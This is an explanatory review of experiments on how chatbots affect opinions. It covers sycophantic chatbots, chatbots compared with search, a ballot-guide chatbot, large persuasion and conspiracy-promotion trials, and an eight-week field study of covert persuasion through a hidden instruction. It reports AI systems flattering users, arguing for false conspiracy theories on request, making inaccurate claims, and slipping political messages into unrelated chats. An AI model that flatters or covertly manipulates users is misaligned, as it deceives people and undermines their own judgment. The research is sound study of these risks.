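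The other half of their explanation is that users allow for flattery. A buyer who knows that a dealer always overrates his cars by two points out of ten can subtract two and still learn which car is better. If people discount a chatbot's praise this way, they are left with information, which tends to pull people with opposite leanings toward the same answer. A chatbot that flatters more than they expect will mislead them, because they subtract too little. This explanation fits the finding that the gap between people narrowed less with the more sycophantic chatbot. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less. But regular users differ from others in many ways besides practice, and nobody observed the discounting itself.

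A simpler explanation is that a chat gives people three more minutes to think, since the no-chat group had no equivalent pause. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between the length of a chat and how much the gap narrowed, but participants partly controlled how long they chatted. Chats with the more sycophantic chatbot took about as long and had almost no effect, so extra time is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing. However, extra thought may have narrowed the gap in that group while flattery widened it again. A group that chatted about something irrelevant would help to settle this.

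A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, either. Two people who disagree about a tax bill should usually move closer together as they learn more, but there is no correct amount to give a stranger. If a chatbot nudges a generous person and a selfish one toward the middle, it may have shown both of them something they had missed, or talked both out of what they really wanted. Participants were more confident after the chat that they had chosen what was best for them, but that doesn't settle the question, because flattery can also make people more confident.

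The setting also limits the result. People made all ten decisions in about an hour, for small sums, on matters most of them had never thought about, such as how much water to save between two growing seasons. Someone who complains to a chatbot about the same colleague every night has a much firmer view, gets replies based only on their own side of the story, and may come to rely on those replies. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity, and suggest politics and conflicts between groups as possible examples.

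### Worse than a critic and better than nobody

Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to repair a conflict than a critical one did. The 30-task experiment used a different comparison, so the two findings need not contradict each other. Suppose 300 people have each wronged a friend, and 100 talk to nobody, 100 to a sycophantic chatbot and 100 to a critical one. The table shows how many apologise in two invented towns.

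| | Apologies in Town A | Apologies in Town B |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 40 | 60 |
| Sycophantic chatbot | 50 | 50 |
| Critical chatbot | 65 | 65 |
| Sycophantic compared with critical | −15 | −15 |
| Sycophantic compared with none | +10 | −10 |

A study with only the two chatbots would get the same result in both towns, 15 fewer apologies with the sycophantic one. In Town A, however, banning the sycophantic chatbot would cost ten apologies if people then talked to nobody, while in Town B it would gain ten. The missing piece is the effect of the critical chatbot compared with none:

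sycophantic − none = (sycophantic − critical) + (critical − none)

In Town A this is −15 + 25 = +10, and in Town B it is −15 + 5 = −10.

Town A is plausible because describing a quarrel in writing may make people see their own part in it, and even a flattering reply may include a sentence about how the friend must feel. The 30-task experiment's results resemble Town A, since the more sycophantic chatbot was worse than the ordinary one at drawing people away from their leanings but no worse than having no chat. But none of the tasks was a personal quarrel, so they can't show which town is more like real life when people ask a chatbot whether to apologise.

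### When the alternative is something to read

In the 30-task experiment, people without a chatbot had no advice. Outside an experiment, many of them would have looked the matter up. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), another study for the UK AI Security Institute, therefore compared chatbots with search engines. The researchers asked 1,147 UK residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements on all four again.

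The two topics that people did not research provide a second baseline. Compared with those, researching a topic raised belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this gain by 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval is wider than the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so the result is consistent with no difference but does not rule out a modest one in either direction. People were faster with the chatbot, averaging 17.9 minutes for both researched topics, compared with 19.8 for search.

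Researching a topic moved people's political opinions in a progressive direction, by 0.23 on the same kind of scale. People who used a search engine moved by almost the same amount as those who used a chatbot, so the shift seems to have come from reading about the topics, whichever tool people used. If the researchers had compared topics researched with a chatbot only to topics nobody had researched, they might have concluded that chatbots push people to the left.

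In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed people's beliefs compared with ordinary GPT-4o. Chatbots and search engines are less distinct now than when the trial compared them, because search engines often place AI summaries above their links and many chatbots search the web.

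An election office can publish information as a document or offer it through a chatbot. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, compared these options with 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. Each voter was assigned one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half received the relevant part of the state's official voter guide. The other half received BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide, so any difference between the groups comes from the format.

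Participants then took a quiz with their guide or chatbot still open. On in-depth questions, whose answers were deep in the guide, BallotBot raised the share of correct answers by 13.7 percentage points, from about 76% to 89%. It made no difference on questions whose answers were in the first page or two. People with the chatbot were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question.

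This quiz measures how well people can find an answer rather than what they know. About a third of all messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that people had pasted in. The two groups scored about the same when Ash and colleagues tested them again a week later, without access to either source. The first quiz is the better guide for voters who check details while filling in a ballot at home, and the second is better for those who read up a couple of days earlier and vote from memory.

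The trial found no clear effect on whether or how people said they had voted. But by the survey after election day, 38% of participants had dropped out, and the estimates for each measure are based on fewer than 270 people. For the minimum wage measure, BallotBot's estimated effect on the "yes" vote was 1 percentage point, give or take about 11. California rejected that measure by 51% to 49%. A shift of less than one and a half points among all voters would have reversed the outcome, and the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

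The official guide may also be too demanding a baseline. Only 54% of the participants who had received it by post said they usually or always read it. For the rest, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a campaign advert or nothing. BallotBot's benefit could therefore be larger than in the trial, if people who don't open the guide would open the chatbot.

Even accurate texts can differ in what they emphasise. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, all factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers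 scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

People who read GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia, a difference of 0.14 SD. The average was 3.67 when the researchers told GPT-4o to frame the events in a liberal way and 3.36 when they told it to use a conservative framing. The default summaries therefore moved opinions about half as far from the Wikipedia average as the liberal ones did.

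Shu and colleagues attribute the difference to a latent bias in GPT-4o. The experiment shows only that people gave more liberal answers after reading GPT-4o's text than after reading Wikipedia's. Because it had no group that read nothing, it cannot show whether GPT-4o moved readers to the left, Wikipedia moved them to the right, or both moved them the same way by different amounts. The default summaries also had no significant effect within the separate groups of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but this one is so close to the limit of detection that the experiment needs repeating.

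Karell, the study's senior author, said in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already hold firm views about them. He also suggested that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot. The experiment can't test this, since each person read two summaries in one sitting.

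### An ordinary chatbot between two altered ones

An experiment that compares an agreeable chatbot with a disagreeable one can include an ordinary chatbot as a third group, to show how existing products compare with both. A fourth group that gets no relevant advice shows which way each chatbot moves people.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did both. In their first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that either had no special instructions, affirmed their views or questioned them. The fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). That chat took up time and attention without offering arguments about guns, and the 30-task experiment had no equivalent. A second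 experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, repeated the design for abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. This suggests that the harm existing products do in a brief conversation about these issues is too small to detect. Without the ordinary chatbots for comparison, readers might have mistaken the whole difference between the two altered chatbots for that harm.

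Ordinary chatbots may do worse at other tasks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle about discovering a hidden rule. Some worked with an unmodified GPT model, and others received feedback chosen to confirm or to contradict their current guess. Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as a sign that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favor of what one already believes. Unlike in most of Conlon and Schwardmann's own tasks, a person with a wrong guess in this puzzle needs to see a counterexample, which an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to offer.

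In a third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested which parts of sycophancy produce its effects. They split the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that presented facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's attitudes, whereas validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in the conversations they studied: the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. A company that reduced its chatbot's compliments but kept its choice of facts just as one-sided might therefore make conversations less pleasant without making users' opinions less extreme.

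## One assigned conversation: the large persuasion experiments

The largest experiments on chatbots test how far a single conversation can move people toward a position the chatbot was assigned to argue for. A political campaign would want a chatbot like this, rather than a sycophantic one that argues for whatever its user already thinks. The design of these experiments draws heavily on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study of conspiracy theories.

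In that study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated. Participants rated the theory again right after the conversation and in later surveys. Arguing against the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

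### What one conversation can measure

Most later experiments follow the same steps. Participants rate their opinion on a numerical scale, have a randomly assigned conversation, and then rate their opinion again. Some rate it once more after a few weeks. In the cleanest version, the control group has a placebo chat, which is a conversation with a chatbot about a harmless subject, like the one about cats and dogs in the gun control experiment.

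People's opinions differ from one another far more than a chat changes them. Adjusting for each person's rating before the chat removes much of that variation, which lets researchers detect shifts of two or three points. This first rating isn't needed to remove confounding, because random assignment does that.

The estimand can be written as

E[Y(persuasive chat) − Y(placebo chat) | the person joins the study and starts the chat]

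These experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation when one takes place, not how many people would ever have one. Outside a paid survey, very few people may have such a conversation.

### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with British adults. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but this counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. Each participant received one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a stance on it from 0 to 100. They then talked to one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for that stance. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

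The conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points toward the chatbot's stance, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with that stance, the average was 15.2 points.

Reading a short message produced much of the effect of a conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. That study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points, so the two results are compatible.

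Hackenburg and colleagues also randomized how the chatbot argued. Relying on facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 without a set strategy. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which has caused much of the alarm about AI in politics, added only 0.4 points. Strategies that produced more factual claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim, although the researchers did not randomize the number of claims.

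Many of the chatbots' claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. But the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling another model to use fabricated information did not significantly change how persuasive it was.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. That is more than twice the gain Hackenburg and colleagues expect from training a model with ten times as much computing power. An estimate of a product's persuasiveness can therefore go out of date when the product is updated, even if its name stays the same.

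### Opposing chatbots before three elections

Voters have usually heard much more about presidential candidates than about a policy picked from a list of 707, so their views of the candidates should be harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The 5,954 people who completed the experiments rated the two leading candidates against each other on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them.

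Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after talking for about six minutes with the chatbot that supported her. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. A six-minute conversation takes far more of a voter's time than an advert does.

Everyone in the election experiments talked to a chatbot that favored one candidate or the other. There was no placebo chat, so the comparison gives only the gap between the two groups, as it did for the sycophantic and critical chatbots. The table shows this gap in the vote people said they would cast if the election were held that day. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were free to use facts.

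| Country | Candidate the chatbot supported | Extra stated votes for that candidate, compared with the opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

Stated support for Harris rose by 2.1 points during a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot. The remaining point of the 3.1-point gap presumably came from the pro-Trump chatbot reducing her support. For a campaign whose opponent had no chatbot, the relevant figure is therefore 2.1 points.

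The Canadian experiment supports the finding about facts. Stated votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the usual chatbot arguing for him, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

The original conspiracy study tested only whether a chatbot could reduce false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could increase belief as well as reduce it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false.

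| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

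The standard GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as a version without OpenAI's safeguards. Instructing the model to be accurate worked much better than the safeguards. With that instruction, it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard model's, because carefully selected facts can point to a false conclusion even if nearly all of them would pass a fact-check individually.

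A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three newer models complied in most conversations. This difference matters to regulators because it shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The researchers could not ethically leave people misinformed, so they corrected everyone straight away, and nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction.

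These experiments had no placebo chat either. Costello and colleagues justify this by noting that belief barely changed in the placebo groups of earlier studies. That is reasonable, but those studies mostly involved people who already believed their theory. People who pick a theory because they are unsure about it may drift more between two ratings. If they do, the claim that promoting and debunking are equally powerful might not hold, but the difference between the two groups, almost 26 points in the first experiment, still would.

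The averages don't show that large shifts in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, belief shifted by 40 points or more for 16% of people whose chatbot argued against the theory, but for only 7% of those whose chatbot argued in favor. Promotion mostly persuaded people that the theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

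### How long the change lasts

The two-month result from 2024 is the strongest evidence that one conversation can have a lasting effect. Effects on political opinions seem to fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the initial effect, or three or four points, remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o and returned a month later. One possible explanation, which no experiment has tested, is that people hear new opposing arguments about politics every week but seldom hear them about an old conspiracy theory.

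The figure for how much of the effect persisted in the American election experiment, often given as "a third", rests on weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. They then used each person's change straight after the chat to predict their change at follow-up, adjusting for their first answer. The coefficient was 0.34, which they interpret as 34% of the effect persisting.

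Such a coefficient can be positive even if the chat did nothing. Suppose people's answers vary randomly by a few points each time, and two voters both start by answering 50, although one's true position is 45 and the other's is 55. The voter at 55 will tend to give the higher answer both after the chat and a month later, so early changes will predict late ones without any persuasion. Lin and colleagues accept that the analysis is correlational, but consider confounding very unlikely because the first two answers were only minutes apart. The short gap does not remove the random variation in the first answer.

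It is safer to compare the randomly assigned groups at follow-up. In that comparison, the effect on candidate preference was 26% as large as the original effect and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect on stated votes for Harris was still detectable, at 3.0 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.5). The data are compatible with a modest lasting effect and, on most measures, with no lasting effect.

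### Signing a petition

Opinions matter to a campaign mainly if people act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group had a placebo chat. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization.

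The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave an extra £0.08, about 5% of their bonus, to the organization behind the petition.

In the second experiment, the chatbot raised support for the petition most when it concentrated on facts about the issue, but this approach raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the chatbot combine several techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

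Hackenburg and colleagues report no significant correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing (r = 0.05 across 15 versions of the chatbot, and r = 0.18 across eight strategies). With so few data points, the true correlation could be 0.5 or more. The results are a good reason to measure actions directly, but they don't establish that persuasion and action are unrelated.

One explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. Similarly, in the American election experiment, each chatbot made its candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote, by just over two points compared with the opposing chatbot. A study that measured only opinions would miss this effect on supporters.

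People can also change their beliefs without wanting to share the new ones. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the percentage of participants who would post in favor of it fell by 24 points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a theory, that percentage rose by no more than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may worry more about their reputation when they post than when they rate their belief on a slider.

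### Paid attention and a supposedly neutral chatbot

Every participant in these studies was paid to take a survey. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the American election study, a referee noted that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Real voters are also busier and more cynical. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same concern about both of their studies. It is mildly reassuring that their British participants were willing to keep talking after they had earned their fee, but these people had already set aside time for a survey.

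A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on what people believe about it. In the election experiments, according to the supplement to the paper, the researchers told American participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed only afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reported instead that participants knew it would try to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists, and was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. The election results may therefore be closer to the effect of a secretly slanted assistant than to that of a campaign's openly partisan chatbot, which might be less persuasive.

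### Topics chosen in advance

Researchers choose topics on which people could change their minds. For part of their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support, so that opinions could shift in either direction. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a theory, which leaves out both firm believers and people who would dismiss it. Both choices probably make the effects larger than they would be for strongly held opinions, though they don't make the comparison unfair.

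Lin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting people choose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, but the researchers still chose the election as the subject. In ordinary use, people have to raise the subject themselves, and those who do may already be looking for reasons to change or keep their views.

### People who leave once the chat has begun

Attrition is a particular problem after the conversation starts, because the chatbot itself may cause it. If people who find the arguments irritating close the window, those who remain will look more persuadable than the full group randomly assigned to the chatbot.

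In the British issue experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment, and the rate varied somewhat between conditions. If 3.5% left the persuasion group and all of them would have answered 50 points lower than the people who stayed, the group's average would be 1.75 points too high. That error would be serious in a comparison between two strategies, but it could not account for an effect of 9 points. The main results also held when Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

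More people dropped out of the election experiments, where 6% of Americans and 10% of Canadians who had completed the opening questions did not finish. Similar dropout rates in both groups do not rule out bias. If Trump supporters quit the pro-Harris chatbot and an equal number of Harris supporters quit the pro-Trump one, both chatbots would seem more persuasive than they were. In the American data, the people who stayed in each group had started with similar preferences, so there is no sign that this happened on a large scale.

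### Answers written by AI

A newer threat is that some participants may be AI programs. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* describes new studies in which researchers warn that AI can rig polls. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that fills in online surveys while posing as a human. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. The short writing test that Hackenburg and colleagues required before their issue experiments would be a weak defense against a language model.

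Random assignment spreads automated respondents evenly across the groups, so they do not act as a confounder. They do change whose reactions the study measures. If a share b of the answers comes from AI, then

measured effect = (1 − b) × effect on people + b × effect on AI answers

Suppose the true effect on people is 9 points and AI writes 10% of the answers. If the chatbot doesn't change those AI-written answers, the measured effect will be 8.1 points. If the AI respondents readily agree with the chatbot and move by 30 points, the measured effect will be 11.1 points. Recruiting more participants from the same source would not correct this error, since the share of answers written by AI would stay the same. Running part of the experiment in person, with the same chatbot and questions, would give researchers a group they know to be human.

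## Eight weeks of ordinary use with a chatbot told to persuade

In the large persuasion experiments, people discussed politics with a chatbot because researchers paid them to. A company that wanted to sway users of its own chatbot would have to do so in conversations whose topics the users chose. It could insert political claims regardless of the topic, as happened in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Or it could have the chatbot wait for a suitable moment and add a sentence or two. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the second approach in a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters.

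### An assistant for everyday use

The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, including web search, file uploads and voice conversations. They emailed almost five million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Those who already used AI could provide a description of their preferences written by their usual chatbot. For four weeks, participants got used to the new chatbot by doing paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

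The chatbot's subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because people should be relatively easy to persuade on it. American politicians rarely discuss UBI, so few voters are likely to hold firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work, money or automation. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

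After the four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned the 3,160 people to three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant for the next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Told to argue against the user's view of UBI | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Overt conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against the user's view of UBI |

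Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. In the covert group, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against UBI. The chatbot was supposed to do this "at most once per conversation, briefly, and only when it fits organically". Another AI model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and the platform cut closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

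### A survey experiment inside the field experiment

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI, had the chat listed in the table, and then answered the questions again. Their answers before the chat show the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. For this comparison, the researchers combined the control group with the overt-conversation group, because both had used the same ordinary assistant until then. The answers after the chat show the effect of one overt conversation, compared with a chat about autumn.

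The overt conversation is a conventional survey experiment, like those that produced most of the earlier results on persuasion. Because it takes place inside the field experiment, both estimates come from the same pool of people, the same issue and the same questions. If the estimates came from separate studies, differences in any of these could explain a gap between them.

| Effect in the direction the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
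|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Yes-or-no support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

One overt conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues call the covert effect statistically significant (p = 0.025), based on a preplanned one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.05, right at the usual threshold. The confidence interval, which is more informative than either p-value, extends down to zero but rules out an average effect above 0.07 SD, a fifth of the overt effect.

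Weekly surveys, each with a single question about UBI, showed no detectable effect in any of the eight weeks and no sign of a gradual increase.

The results differed widely depending on whether the chatbot argued for or against UBI. Covert persuasion moved opponents of UBI 0.057 SD toward it, while the overt conversation moved them 0.22 SD, about four times as far. Supporters moved 0.022 SD away from UBI after covert persuasion and 0.42 SD after the overt conversation, nearly twenty times as far. The chatbot brought up UBI less often when it had to argue against it, and it frequently conceded the policy's benefits first. The researchers split the results this way after seeing the data, and both covert estimates are imprecise. Still, for a company that wanted to promote UBI, the fourfold gap would be more relevant than the tenfold average.

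### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this idea to chatbots. It can be written as

average effect on everyone = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

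In a survey experiment, the chatbot raises the target topic in all or nearly all conversations. In the field experiment, it raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so.

To find the effect on those who did receive the message, Velez and colleagues calculated a complier effect. Compliers here are people who had at least one conversation arguing against their view of UBI, and who would not have had one without the hidden instruction. The instruction raised the share of people with such a conversation by 51 percentage points, so

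complier effect = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If these conversations had worked as well as the overt one, the average effect across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The observed effect was a fifth of that. Rarity explains only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five is there because the message had a much smaller effect on the people who received it.

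The calculation assumes that the instruction changed attitudes only through conversations in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. It also treats a person who saw one passing remark the same as a person who saw five. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the upper limit of the confidence interval for the complier effect is 0.14 SD, far below the effect of the overt conversation.

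### Why the message did so little

When the chatbot raised UBI covertly, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. They also came in the middle of a conversation about something else, and the participant may not have wanted to pursue them.

The models could persuade people. In a test with 1,000 people before the launch, a single conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, which participants on the platform could choose instead. Only 28% of participants used Claude at any point in the eight weeks, so a company that gave everyone its strongest model might have had a larger effect.

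A pilot on the same platform suggests that assigning a topic mattered. In July, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to emphasize social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks. The pilot also used hidden persuasion on participants' own assistant, but it told them what to discuss.

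Timing also favored the overt conversation, since participants rated UBI again within minutes of finishing it, while people in the covert group might have read their last sentence about UBI weeks before the final survey. Among participants who had a suitable opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the complier effect was about 0.14 SD, or two fifths of the overt effect. For openings in the previous seven days, it was 0.09 SD. These participants were not a random subset, but the pattern suggests that forgetting explains part of the gap.

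A fair comparison would measure the overt effect weeks later too. The researchers had planned a second survey for four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a rough guide, in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for lower tuition fees, and 57% of its effect remained after five weeks. If the effect of the overt conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.20 SD, which is still three times the complier effect of covert persuasion.

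Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, may also have made the overt conversation look more persuasive. Participants answered the same questions twice in one sitting, with an openly persuasive chat in between, whereas covert persuasion gave them much less of a hint about what the researchers expected.

### More exposure without more effect

If covert persuasion works, people who are exposed to more of it should change their minds more. But comparing participants who had many conversations about UBI with those who had few would be misleading, because people who often discuss money and jobs may differ in their politics. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by taking each participant's conversations from before the random assignment, replaying them with the hidden instruction switched on, and counting how often the chatbot raised UBI.

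In the covert group, people with higher predicted exposure did have more persuasive conversations over the eight weeks, averaging 1.87 in the top third and 0.78 in the bottom third. But the effect on attitudes was no larger for them.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants in the covert group had 1.2 persuasive conversations on average, so an effect of 0.034 SD is roughly 0.03 SD per conversation. If every conversation had the same effect, the highest third would show an effect only about 0.03 SD larger than the lowest. With around 840 people in each third across the whole experiment, a difference that small would be very hard to detect. The result is therefore evidence against a steep increase with exposure, but it is compatible with effects that add up slowly.

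### What users noticed

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitude change, not whether people find the attempt legitimate. In the field experiment, participants also rated the assistant. Compared with the control group, the covert group agreed more that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (0.11 SD each). All four differences only just reached statistical significance after correction for the number of questions asked.

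The hidden instruction changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than three times as much as their opinion of UBI, measured in standard deviations, which is a poor tradeoff for a company with paying customers. However, the covert group trusted the assistant about as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages. The message count is weak evidence of whether customers would leave, because participants were paid to have ten conversations a week.

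An average shift of 0.13 points on a five-point scale could mean that a few participants recognized the pattern while most noticed nothing, or that many felt slightly uneasy. All the participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary customers. By comparison, people rated the overt chat 1.55 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn on how much it tried to persuade them.

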